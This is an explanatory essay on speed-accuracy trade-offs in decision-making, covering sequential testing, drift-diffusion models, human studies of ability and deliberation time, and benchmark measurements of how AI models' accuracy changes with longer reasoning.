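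This takes 59 flips on average. Someone who fixed the number of flips beforehand would need about 140 for the same accuracy. Wald's rule takes fewer on average because it stops early when the results are lopsided and uses many flips only when they stay close.

The number of flips depends much more on the strength of the evidence than on the accuracy we want. A coin that lands on its favoured side 70% of the time has twice the edge over a fair coin that the 60% coin has. A lead of six is enough, and the average falls to 15 flips, about a quarter as many. If we keep the 60% coin but want mistakes to be nearly ninety times rarer, the lead has to rise from 12 to 23, and the average rises to 115 flips, not quite double.

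Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, among all rules that make errors no more often than this one, this rule needs the fewest observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Moehlis and colleagues sketch a version of the proof that assigns a penalty to each observation and each kind of error, then shows that for some set of penalties Wald's test has the lowest total penalty of any rule. A rival that made no more errors but needed fewer observations would have a lower total, which is a contradiction.

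The guarantee applies only to averages, so a single decision can still take a very long time. It also assumes that the observations are independent and that the decider knows how probable each one is under both hypotheses. It doesn't specify where to set the limits, which depends on how bad errors and delays are.

### Drift, noise and threshold

If we take the logarithm of the ratio, each head adds a fixed amount and each tail subtracts it. If we then make the observations smaller and more frequent, the running total turns into a continuous path that drifts towards the right answer while noise pushes it about. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, write the simplest form of the model as

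d*x* = *A* d*t* + *c* d*W*

Here *x* is the evidence so far, which starts at zero. The drift rate *A* is the average rate at which evidence for the right answer accumulates, *c* is the size of the noise, and d*W* is a random increment. The decider chooses the right answer if *x* reaches +*z* and the wrong one if it reaches −*z*, where *z* is the decision threshold. Psychologists use the model to explain how quickly and accurately people and monkeys make judgments such as whether a cloud of dots on a screen is moving left or right.

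Two formulas follow:

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2*Az*/*c*²))

mean decision time = (*z*/*A*) × tanh(*Az*/*c*²)

The function tanh rises from zero and levels off at one. For high thresholds the mean time is therefore close to *z*/*A*, the distance to the threshold divided by the drift. With *A* and *c* both set to 1, and time in arbitrary units, the formulas give:

| Threshold *z* | Error rate | Mean decision time |
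|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.93 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 2.99 |

Each step up in the threshold costs roughly one more unit of time and makes errors about seven times rarer.

Ability and difficulty both act through the drift rate, *A*. A more capable decider has a higher drift rate on the same problem, and a harder problem lowers the drift rate of any decider. A strong model on a hard question may therefore have the same drift rate as a weak model on an easy one.

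### How high stakes and ability change the best decision time

To find the best threshold, we need to weigh errors against time. Wald and Wolfowitz used a simple weighted sum of the two, and the psychologist Ward Edwards later worked out which threshold minimises it. If *k* is the cost of an error, measured in units of decision time, the decider should minimise

cost = decision time + *k* × error rate

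With *k* = 100, a mistake is as bad as waiting 100 units of time.

For high thresholds and *c* = 1, the decision time is about *z*/*A* and the error rate is about exp(−2*Az*). Raising the threshold slightly adds 1/*A* to the time and removes 2*Ak* × exp(−2*Az*) from the expected cost of errors, per unit of *z*. The best threshold is where these two are equal, which gives exp(2*Az*) = 2*A*²*k*, and so

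best decision time ≈ ln(2*A*²*k*) / (2*A*²)

The stakes appear only inside the logarithm, because each further unit of time cuts the error rate by a constant factor. The drift rate appears squared in the denominator, because evidence grows in proportion to time but noise grows only in proportion to the square root of time. A decider with half the drift rate therefore needs four times as long to reach the same accuracy.

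The approximation fails when the drift rate is very low, so these figures come from the exact condition that Edwards derived:

| Drift rate *A* | Best time at *k* = 100 | Error rate at *k* = 100 | Best time at *k* = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 38% | 379 |
| 0.22 | 13.6 | 14% | 95 |
| 0.5 | 7.2 | 2.3% | 21.6 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 0.5% | 6.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1% | 1.7 |

At a drift rate of 1, multiplying the penalty for errors by 1,000 raises the best time only from 2.6 to 6.1. Changes in ability have a much larger effect. At *k* = 100, halving the drift rate raises the best time from 2.6 to 7.2, and doubling the rate cuts it to 0.8.

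So on a fixed problem with fixed stakes, a more capable decider should usually be both faster and more accurate. Raising the stakes could in principle cancel the gain in speed, but the increase would have to be enormous. A decider whose drift rate doubled from 1 to 2 would go back to taking 2.6 units of time only if the penalty for an error became about 1.3 million times as large.

Harder problems are a more plausible reason for capable systems to be slow. If difficulty rises in step with ability, the drift rate stays the same and so does the best decision time. If difficulty rises faster, decisions get slower. Barnett made a similar argument when he predicted that customers would give each new generation of models larger and more complex problems. His conclusion holds only if the problems get harder at least as fast as the models improve.

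The top rows of the table are more favourable to him. A decider with very little ability should hardly think at all, because evidence arrives too slowly to be worth the wait. At *k* = 100 and a drift rate of 0.1, it should decide after about six units and accept being wrong 38% of the time. If its drift rate rises to 0.22, it should take more than twice as long. Bogacz and colleagues find that the best decision time peaks at about 0.136*k*, where the error rate is about 13.5%, and then falls as ability rises further. An AI system that has just started to make progress on a type of problem could therefore slow down as it improves, at least for a while.

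Stakes also matter far more on problems like these. Raising *k* from 100 to 100,000 makes the best decision time 64 times as long at a drift rate of 0.1, but only 2.4 times as long at a drift rate of 1. With *k* at 100,000, the best decision time peaks at about 13,600 units, at a drift rate of 0.007. The theory therefore allows very slow decisions when the stakes are extremely high and the system can barely tell the options apart.

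### Why the gap between decisions matters

The cost formula treats each decision separately. But a decider often faces a series of them, and time spent on one delays the next. It may then do better to maximise its reward rate, the number of correct decisions per unit of time:

reward rate = (1 − error rate) / (decision time + *D*)

Here *D* is the gap between one decision and the start of the next, which includes carrying out the decision and waiting for a new problem. Moehlis and colleagues calculate the best thresholds for a range of gaps. With *A* and *c* equal to 1, those thresholds imply:

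| Gap *D* | Best threshold | Mean decision time | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 48% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 31% |
| 10 | 1.45 | 1.3 | 5% |
| 100 | 2.64 | 2.6 | 0.5% |

The longer the decider must wait for the next problem, the more care it should take. If the next problem arrives almost at once, it should guess and move on, since a wrong guess wastes only a moment. The best decision time again rises and then falls with ability, and according to Bogacz and colleagues it never exceeds about a fifth of the wait between problems.

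A delay after each mistake affects the best threshold in the same way as a longer gap between tasks. A coding agent that can start its next task immediately but loses an hour to repairs after each mistake should be exactly as careful as one that always waits an hour between tasks. Without such a penalty, an AI system with a full queue of work would have good reason to decide hastily.

However, a queue limits an AI system less than it limits a person, because another copy can take the next job while the first is still thinking. The only drawbacks of a slow decision are then the computing time it uses and any harm from the delay, so the earlier formula with *k* fits better. That formula also suits rare decisions, such as a merger that a company considers once in ten years, because the company doesn't gain much by finishing sooner to start on the next one.

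A decider that is unsure where the best threshold lies also has reason to be somewhat slower than the formulas suggest. With a gap of 10 in the table above, a threshold that is 0.5 too low loses about 3.1% of the reward rate, but one that is 0.5 too high loses only 1.6%. Bogacz and colleagues show that this asymmetry holds in general for small mistakes. People do tend to set their thresholds too high in laboratory tasks, although practice reduces the tendency, according to earlier experiments described in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* (Karşılar, Simen and colleagues, 2014).

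### Thresholds that fall with time

So far the decider has known how hard its problem is. When easy and hard problems are mixed together, it can judge difficulty from the time it has already spent. A problem that is still undecided after a long time is probably hard, and more thought will help little. Boehm, Hawkins and colleagues (2015), in *Of monkeys and men*, review the argument that the decider should then accept weaker evidence as time passes, by lowering its threshold, and move on to a problem that may be easier.

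A deadline gives the decider another reason to accept weaker evidence as time passes. If a late answer earns nothing and a guess between two options is right half the time, the decider should always answer before the deadline, however weak its evidence. Karşılar and colleagues describe calculations by Frazier and Yu in which the best evidence threshold falls towards zero as the deadline approaches. It starts to fall earlier when the deadline is shorter or the decider has a poorer sense of time.

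People may not lower their thresholds this way. Karşılar and colleagues had ten people judge the direction of moving dots, with deadlines of 0.8 or 1 second. A falling threshold should have reduced accuracy to chance for answers given just before the deadline. Accuracy declined only slightly, and a model with a constant threshold could explain the decline. Boehm and colleagues found the wider evidence mixed. Falling thresholds fitted better when the subjects had practised a lot or had to wait for their rewards, but constant thresholds fitted just as well in other experiments. The gain in reward rate from a falling threshold may also be small.

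An AI system trained on problems of mixed difficulty, with some penalty for every token, might learn to cut short its longest deliberations when it is making no progress. Its slowest decisions would then be among its least reliable, because it would have made them on the weakest evidence, and an overseer would be wrong to treat a long delay as a sign of care.

### Choices between near-equal options

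In most laboratory tasks, only the one right answer earns a reward. In *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs*, Pirrone, Stafford and Marshall (2014) object that most natural choices are different. An animal choosing between two pieces of food gets the value of whichever it picks, even if the other was better. If the two are equally good, it cannot make an error, so it should take either one immediately.

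A decider with a constant threshold does the opposite, spending the most time when the options are equal and the choice matters least. The drift rate is then zero, and the mean decision time becomes *z*²/*c*². With a threshold of 2 and *c* = 1, that is 4 units, about twice the 1.93 units it takes when the drift rate is 1.

The stakes of a decision therefore depend on how much worse the wrong option is, which may have little to do with the total amount of money involved. Suppose a company has to choose between two sites for a $1 billion factory, and their lifetime profits would differ by only $1 million. Choosing the wrong site would cost the company at most $1 million.

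A small difference between the options also tends to be harder to detect. As an illustration, let both the drift rate and the cost of an error shrink in proportion to the difference:

| Difference in value | Drift rate *A* | Cost of an error *k* | Best decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 5.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.06 |

When the difference between the options is halved, a longer decision becomes worthwhile, but when it is cut to a tenth, the decider should choose almost immediately. Barnett's argument about important decisions therefore applies to fewer of them than it may seem to, because it holds only when the options differ by a lot in ways that are hard to see.

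The objection has limits, though. A decider usually has to think for a while to find out that its options are close. Pirrone and colleagues also make an exception for life-or-death decisions, such as whether a rustling in the grass is a predator, where one mistake is much worse than the other.

They also describe a model of how honeybee swarms choose a nest site, which gives a reason to wait even when the options are equal. In the model, a swarm soon picks at random between two equally good sites, but if both are equally poor it waits for a time in case a better one turns up. An AI system with two bad plans might also benefit from looking for a third, and the formulas for drift and threshold don't include the time this search would take.

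### Errors that more thinking cannot remove

The model was designed for quick judgements about noisy signals, and AI reasoning differs from these in several ways. One is that the drift may not always point towards the right answer. The simple version of the model assumes that it does, so a decider can reduce its error rate as far as it likes by raising the threshold. If the drift rate varies from problem to problem, it will be negative for some of them, and no amount of thinking will get those right.

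Bogacz and colleagues show that when drift rates vary between problems, the error rate cannot fall below the share of problems with negative drift. If drift rates follow a normal distribution with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, that share is 2.3%. Thinking longer about these problems makes a wrong answer more likely. With a drift rate of −0.5, raising the threshold from 1 to 3 increases the chance of a wrong answer from 73% to 95%. An AI system that has misread a clause in a merger contract may be in this position, since each further hour of analysis builds on the same misreading.

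Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of the error in current models is of this kind. They separated bias (giving the same wrong answer every time) from variance (giving different answers on different attempts). In one experiment, they sampled OpenAI's o4-mini 320 times on each question in GPQA, a test of scientific reasoning, and averaged the answers in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, and bias did not change.

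Hägele and colleagues also found that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer. This suggests that averaging can reduce many of the mistakes models make on hard questions. But they averaged over separate attempts, which can run in parallel, so the result supports using more computation rather than taking more time. They add that an agent acting in the world often can't average over attempts, because it can't undo what it has done and try again.

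### Evidence that has to be worked out

In the drift-diffusion model, evidence arrives from outside and the decider only has to add it up. A language model often has all the relevant information from the start and uses its thinking time to work out what follows from it.

Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, tested this with a task similar to the coin example. They showed seven language models a sequence of 20 to 60 letters, one at a time, and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. They varied the length of the sequence and the strength of the evidence, meaning one letter's lead as a share of the total. The models could answer directly or think first.

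When the models answered without thinking, most of their answers were little better than guesses and depended too much on the last few letters. When they thought first, they recounted the letters and did much better. The length of their reasoning depended far more on the number of letters than on the strength of the evidence. In the drift-diffusion model, evidence four times as strong would cut the decision time to a sixteenth for the same accuracy. The language models shortened their reasoning only modestly when the evidence was stronger, because they had to count every letter however lopsided the result was.

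The models in this experiment were small, and leading systems might count without writing anything down. But the point also applies to harder work. An engineer checking whether a bridge will stand has to finish the calculation, even if the answer turns out to be obvious. For problems like this, decision time depends on how many steps the calculation needs, and stopping halfway may leave nothing better than a guess.

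Greater ability does not clearly make slow decisions more likely, because a more capable system may need fewer steps. *When More Is Less* (Wu et al., 2025) reports, from theory and tests on real models, that accuracy first rises and then falls as a chain of thought gets longer. A short chain forces the model to take steps that are too hard for it, while a long one gives errors more chances to build up. The best chain is longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models, which can take larger steps reliably.

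*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using different mathematics. In its theory, the best number of steps is inversely proportional to the number of the problem's dimensions that the model's internal state captures. So theories in which the system derives its evidence agree with the drift-diffusion model about the effect of ability on a fixed problem. But they disagree with it about what makes a decision long, and they allow that some problems may require a minimum number of steps, however able the system is.

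### More than two options

Wald's proof covers a choice between two hypotheses, but a language model answering an open question could give any of thousands of answers. Parallel sampling commonly draws 40 or 64 answers and takes the most frequent. *ConSol* (2025) instead adapts Wald's test to stop sampling once one answer is reliably ahead.

The number of samples this takes depends on the gap between the leading answer and the others, much as decision time depends on the drift rate. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) cites theoretical work by Huang and colleagues in which the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the gap when the system counts votes, but only with the inverse of the gap when it has a verifier to score each answer. If the gap is a tenth as large, voting takes about 100 times as many samples and a verifier about ten times as many. A system that can check its own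 work would therefore slow down much less on hard problems. Since the samples are independent, it could also draw most of them at the same time.

A case is harder if nobody has listed the options, as when a chief executive looks for a new strategy. Neither Wald's test nor its extensions can determine when to stop looking, because they all start with a set of answers to choose from.

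## Whether abler people take longer over hard problems

The theory predicts that a more capable decider will usually be faster on a given problem, unless the problem is so hard that a weaker decider does best to give up early. Psychologists have timed people of differing ability on both easy and hard questions, so we can check this prediction against their results.

### Faster on easy questions, slower on hard ones

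Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, analysed data from 1,176 adults in the Human Connectome Project, an American research programme that collects brain scans and test scores. The participants took a 24-question matrix test, in which they worked out the rule behind a pattern and chose the missing piece. The questions became steadily harder and had no time limit. People with higher general intelligence were faster on separate tests of simple mental speed but took longer to reach correct answers on the matrix test, with a correlation of 0.5 between intelligence and the typical time for a correct answer.

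This could simply be because the test ends after five wrong answers in a row, so abler people get further and face harder questions, which take everyone longer. Schirner and colleagues ruled this out by comparing people on one question at a time. Abler people gave correct answers faster on the first eight questions and more slowly on the remaining sixteen.

Guessing might explain part of this, though, because the test is multiple choice and the analysis covers only correct answers. Suppose that solving a hard question takes 40 seconds, that people who can't solve it guess after five seconds, and that one guess in five is right. If 80% of an abler group can solve the question, the group's correct answers take 38 seconds on average. If only 20% of a weaker group can solve it, nearly half of that group's correct answers are lucky guesses, and the average is 24 seconds. The abler group looks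 slower even though everyone who solves the question takes the same time.

To look for a mechanism, Schirner and colleagues also built computer models of the brains of 650 participants. Each model had 379 regions, and an algorithm adjusted the balance of excitation and inhibition between them until the simulated activity matched that person's scans. The researchers then connected each model to a simulated decision circuit. The models of people with higher matrix scores took longer to decide and made fewer mistakes, apparently because more synchronised activity let evidence build up for longer before the circuit settled on an option.

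The simulations suggest how a brain could trade speed for accuracy, but they add little to the evidence that abler people do so. The strong correlations appeared only when Schirner and colleagues averaged over groups of people, which removes most of the differences between individuals. Across individuals, the correlation between synchrony in the model and time per correct answer was 0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. Average connectivity between brain regions, the measure they focused on, did not correlate significantly with general intelligence. They also accept that many other mechanisms could explain the same data.

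### How abler people can be both faster and slower

Schirner and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 172 studies, with 53,542 participants, which found that more intelligent people have shorter reaction times. The drift-diffusion model can accommodate this alongside the matrix results if abler people have a higher drift rate and also set a higher threshold. On an easy question, evidence builds up so fast that the higher threshold costs little time. On a hard question the drift is weak for everyone, and the time taken depends mostly on the threshold. In this made-up example, the abler person has twice the drift rate:

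| Question | Person | Drift rate | Threshold | Mean time | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Weaker | 2 | 1.2 | 0.59 | 0.8% |
| Easy | Abler | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | under 0.1% |
| Hard | Weaker | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 38% |
| Hard | Abler | 0.4 | 2 | 3.3 | 17% |

The abler person is about 15% quicker on the easy question but takes more than twice as long on the hard one.

A lower threshold may be the weaker person's best strategy. *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate* (Taylor, Brown and Evans, 2025) points out that people who are worse at a task should decide more hastily, other things being equal. This corresponds to the part of the theory in which the best decision time rises with ability, before it falls again. If that is what happened in the matrix test, abler people were slower only on questions near the limit of their ability. Someone far abler than anyone in the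 sample might answer question 24 as quickly as the participants answered question 1.

Matrix puzzles also differ from the judgements the model was designed for, because they take several steps and a mistake in one can spoil the answer. Prystawski and Goodman (2025), in *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, taught 162 people how neighbouring lights in a chain of five were connected, then asked them to predict one light from another up to four steps away. Half had only five seconds per question. The researchers expected this group to do especially badly when the lights were further apart, because they would have no time to reason. Instead, the time limit reduced accuracy by a similar amount at every distance, as if people still took every step, but less carefully.

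Suppose each step goes wrong with probability *p*. Two mistakes cancel out, because each light is either on or off, so the chance of a right answer after *n* steps is

(1 + (1 − 2*p*)^*n*) / 2

Cutting *p*, the chance of an error at each step, from 10% to 2% raises accuracy from 90% to 98% on a one-step question, but from 70% to 92% on a four-step one. Extra care at each step therefore improves accuracy more on long problems, which gives able people another reason to slow down on them.

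### Do people choose the best threshold?

People may also be slow because they dislike making mistakes, even when speed would earn them more. In *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?* (2009), Bogacz, Hu and colleagues paid participants one cent for each correct judgement, with a $100 prize for the highest earner. Each block in the first experiment lasted seven minutes, so time spent on one judgement left less for the others. When the gap between judgements was longer, people took more time and made fewer errors, as the theory predicts. But on average they were slower and more accurate than would have earned them the most.

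The 30–50% of participants who earned the most matched the theory. This is partly because Bogacz and colleagues selected them by earnings, and people with thresholds close to the best one tend to earn more. The rest may have been trying to maximise a mixture of reward rate and accuracy, a possibility Boehm and colleagues also raise.

Evans, Bennett and Brown (2018), in *Optimal or not; depends on the task*, argue that earlier experiments made people look too cautious. Most of those experiments left very short gaps between judgements, so the best strategy was extremely hasty. Evans and colleagues made students wait 0.8 seconds after a correct answer and 2.6 seconds after a wrong one, which made more care worthwhile. After about ten blocks of practice, the average threshold for deciding was close to the best one. Individuals still varied widely, with about as many too hasty as too cautious.

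*Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making* (Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues, 2015) found that people came close to the best reward rate when they combined information from several senses. But some experiments reviewed by Taylor and colleagues suggest that people become more over-cautious as a task gets harder. Some of the extra time people spend on hard problems may therefore gain them very little, and training an AI system to maximise reward would not obviously make it spend that extra time too.

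A recent experiment with pairs helps separate caution from ability. In *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads*, Kuroda, Tump and Kurvers (2025) showed 84 people a burst of red and blue dots for a third of a second and asked which colour was more common. When people worked alone, slower individuals were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.57. The difference in speed came from their thresholds, meaning how much evidence they needed before answering. People with higher drift rates, who were better at seeing the difference between the colours, were not clearly faster or slower, and they showed no clear tendency to set higher thresholds.

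So the slower people in this experiment were more accurate because they were more careful, not because they had more ability. This result gives less support than the correlation suggests to the idea that ability makes people slower. It also counts somewhat against the explanation in the table above, although people may set thresholds differently for puzzles that take minutes than for quick judgements about dots.

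Kuroda and colleagues then let two people work side by side and see each other's answers as they came in. The less cautious member usually answered first, and the other tended to follow. The pair's average accuracy depended on the hastier member's threshold, while the more careful member's made no clear difference. People were still no less accurate in pairs than alone, because the hasty members became more careful and paid more attention to their partners.

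### Do language models slow down on the same problems?

Language models tend to write more on problems that take people longer. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) compared the length of a model's chain of thought with human response times. The study used seven types of problem and counted the models' tokens instead of seconds because a model's running time depends largely on its hardware (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*, 2025). Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and puzzles with coloured grids took the most, though nobody had designed the models to match people in this way.

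*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the correlation averaged 0.57 between problems of the same type and was 0.97 between types. The 0.97 is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares only seven averages.

The pattern also holds for questions without a clear right answer. Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, asked 1,854 Americans which of two invented social media posts was more likely to break a policy on hateful content, and gave the same pairs to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. People took just over a second longer on pairs where a model's token count was one standard deviation higher. When both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, people took 4.5 seconds longer and all three models used many more tokens.

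But the models differed greatly in how much they wrote. On average, o3 used about 300 tokens per pair, Gemini 900 and Grok 1,600. At 100 tokens per second, o3 would take 3 seconds and Grok 16, compared with a median of 11 seconds for people. So although all three models slowed down on roughly the same pairs as people did, we can't use that correlation to predict how long a future system will take.

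### People who fail often stop early, while models keep going

Even if people and models find the same problems hard, they may respond to the difficulty differently. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, distinguishes noticing that a problem is hard from deciding how much more thought to give it. Wang reanalysed data from people and six reasoning models, comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. Hard problems take longer and produce more failures, so comparing attempts across different problems would make failed attempts look slow for both people and models.

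On 400 puzzles with coloured grids, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones. The estimates pointed in the same directions for questions about everyday physical and social situations, although the human difference was not statistically significant. On a third task, about logical relations, Wang analysed people and models separately and found that successful attempts were longer for both. The models made only five to eight errors each on that task, so the result for them is uncertain.

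People did not always give up quickly when they failed. In failed attempts at the grid puzzles, they made a median of 16 changes to the grid in the fastest quarter and 79 in the slowest. The models' failed attempts contained more phrases such as "wait" and "actually" on the grid puzzles, and more repetition on the logical task, even after Wang adjusted for the length of the attempts.

Each model tried each puzzle only once, so Wang could compare models that failed a puzzle with models that solved it, but could not compare one model's failed and successful attempts on the same puzzle. All six models also had public weights, and leading commercial systems may behave differently. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* (2025) did include commercial models. On multiple-choice questions about surgery, o3 took a median of 2.5 seconds when it was wrong and 2.0 seconds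 when it was right, but the questions it got wrong may have been harder.

Wang suggests that people and models might differ in how much they expect to gain from further thought, or in the drawbacks it has for them. A person who is stuck uses up time and effort by thinking longer. A language model has no such drawback unless its developers build one into training, for example by penalising long answers. It may even learn to write more if its rewards happen to favour long responses.

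### What differences between people can tell us about machines

We can't infer from a correlation between individuals what happens when one individual changes. Skilled typists, for example, are faster and more accurate than beginners, but any typist who speeds up makes more mistakes. Abler people took longer over the hard questions on the matrix test, but this doesn't show that making someone abler would slow them down on those questions, still less that making an AI system more capable would slow it down.

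Developers can also change a model's ability and caution separately, whereas each person comes with a particular combination of the two. They can train a stronger model and then penalise it for every token it uses, or give a weak model a huge token budget. Hu and Wang found that low, medium and high effort settings made little difference to how two OpenAI models divided their reasoning among problems, and conclude that this division is mostly fixed in training. However, the settings barely changed the amount of reasoning on several tasks, so this was not a strong test. They also cite an experiment in which smaller models learned to imitate the written reasoning of a larger one. The average correlation with human response times fell from 0.64 to 0.34, which suggests that how closely a model resembles people in this respect depends on how developers train it.

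The human evidence shows that greater ability does not always mean faster decisions. It gives some support to Barnett's argument on problems close to the limit of a system's ability, and to his critic's on easier ones. Wang proposes to measure directly how much a system gains from thinking longer, by giving the same model the same problem many times with randomly chosen token budgets and recording how often it is right. If accuracy keeps rising with the budget, the extra successes justify the time spent on long failures. If accuracy levels off while the model keeps writing, the extra time is wasted.

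## How much accuracy AI systems gain from longer thinking

Several groups have measured how accuracy changes with thinking time, though by rougher methods than the one Wang proposes. Epoch AI timed language models on three tests and recorded how often each was right. It then picked out the frontier, meaning the models that no other model beat on both speed and accuracy. Along that frontier, a model with half the error rate typically takes about 2 to 6 times as long:

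| Test | Questions | Increase in runtime for half the errors | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 6.0 times | 5.3–11.3 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Competition mathematics | 2.8 times | 2.4–3.3 |
| MATH Level 5 | Easier competition mathematics | 1.7 times | 1.5–2.4 |

Suppose a system takes 30 seconds per question and gets 8% of them wrong, and its owner wants to cut that to 1%. The error rate must halve three times, from 8% to 4%, 2% and then 1%. If each halving doubles the runtime, a question takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as long, or 4 minutes. If each halving multiplies the runtime by six, a question takes 216 times as long, or 1.8 hours.

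### Why the shape of the curve matters

Epoch AI's fit is a power law:

error rate = *a* × *T*^(−*b*)

Here *T* is the runtime, *a* is a constant and *b* measures how quickly errors fall as runtime increases. If halving the errors takes twice the runtime, *b* is 1, and if it takes six times the runtime, *b* is about 0.39.

In the drift-diffusion model, the error rate falls exponentially with time, so cutting it from 8% to 1% would take only 2.2 times as long, or 66 seconds instead of 30.

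Barnett's argument about important decisions is much stronger if accuracy follows a power law, because the best decision time then grows much faster with the stakes. If we again minimize the sum of the decision time and *k* times the error rate, the best decision time is proportional to *k*^(1/(1+*b*)). If errors matter 1,000 times as much, the best time is about 32 times as long when *b* is 1, and about 145 times as long when *b* is 0.39. In the drift-diffusion model with a drift rate of 1, it was only 2.4 times as long.

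A mixture of easy and hard questions could produce such a curve. The error rate on each question might fall exponentially with thinking time, but the system soon gets the easy ones right, and the remaining errors are on questions where thinking helps more slowly. The average of these exponential curves can follow a power law if the questions vary widely enough in difficulty.

The data can't support a forecast of hours-long decisions, though. Each frontier has only 8 to 12 points, from models released between 2023 and the middle of 2025, and none averaged more than two and a half minutes per question. Epoch AI ran the models on the providers' own hardware, on different dates in 2025, and providers change how fast they serve a model. OpenAI and Google made most of the models on the frontiers, and when their models are excluded, the increases in runtime were larger, at 8.9, 3.0 and 2.5 times.

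More importantly, the frontier consists of different models. The slower ones are often also larger or better trained, so part of their higher accuracy does not come from longer thinking.

### Giving the same model more time

Epoch AI's data also include some models at several settings. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, gave these results with different limits on its thinking:

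| Thinking limit (tokens) | GPQA time | GPQA accuracy | OTIS time | OTIS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None allowed | 12 s | 67% | 23 s | 29% |
| 16,000 | 44 s | 76% | 165 s | 53% |
| 32,000 | 78 s | 78% | 236 s | 71% |
| 59,000 | 135 s | 79% | 340 s | 69% |

On the science questions, the error rate fell from 33% to 21% as the runtime rose elevenfold, with most of the gain coming from the first 16,000 tokens. If that trend continued, halving the error rate would take about 40 times as long, compared with six times along the frontier. On the mathematics test, it would take about ten times as long, compared with 2.8 times along the frontier. So the owner of a particular model gains less accuracy from waiting than they would by moving along the frontier, and may do better to switch to another model.

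The gains can be much larger when a model's first guess is poor. Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, showed four chatbots the kind of eye chart on which every symbol is a letter E turned in one of four directions. The chatbots had to report which way each of the 61 letters pointed, in a fast mode and a thinking mode:

| Model | Fast accuracy | Fast time | Thinking accuracy | Thinking time |
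|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 64.1% | 8 s | 96.6% | 85 s |
| Gemini | 43.0% | 11 s | 64.4% | 46 s |
| GPT | 97.0% | 70 s | 93.3% | 104 s |

Grok made about a tenth as many errors when it took about ten times as long, so each halving of its errors took roughly twice the time. Claude gained less than three percentage points from thinking, and GPT did slightly worse.

Wasif and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models performed in fast mode. In that mode, 73% of Grok's errors were letters it reported as facing right, the way an E normally faces. With more time, it could find the upright stroke of each letter and work out which side was open. GPT already read almost every letter correctly in fast mode, so it had little to gain. In thinking mode, 80% of its errors were letters it reported as facing up. Wasif and colleagues suggest that further reasoning sometimes overturned a correct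 first answer.

The times are approximate because people measured them with stopwatches, and they include time spent handling the chat window and writing out the answers. GPT's fast mode took almost as long as Grok's thinking mode, so the name of a setting is a poor guide to how long a system takes to decide.

On some questions of judgement, more reasoning seems to change little. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked models about cases where the wording of a rule conflicts with its purpose. In one such case, a household bans shoes to keep the floor clean, and someone walks in wearing brand-new shoes. Raising the reasoning effort made no detectable difference to how most of the reasoning models applied the rules, although it led GPT-oss and Claude Sonnet 5 to give more weight to a rule's purpose. These questions have no agreed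 right answer, so the experiment can't measure accuracy. The cases were also only a few sentences long, so they gave the models far less to work out than a judge faces with thousands of pages of evidence.

### Budgets of millions of tokens

Most of these runs lasted seconds or minutes. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, allowed much longer ones. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They gave each run a budget of 5 to 100 million tokens, let the model summarise its earlier work when it ran out of room, and allowed it to submit up to 999 answers on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. On those five, they compared the results with what the same runs had achieved by the point where published tests usually stop:

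| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

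The two large gains varied widely between models. The gain on TerminalBench was small partly because the usual budget was already large, and all six models were still improving when they ran out of tokens. All ten models tested on a set of hacking exercises were also still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, however, every model had levelled off by 16,000 tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra computation helps when the model can use it to do something useful, such as try another approach, run a program or check a result. A model attacking a computer network learns something from every failed attempt, whereas a model answering a medical question without tools can only reread what it has already written.

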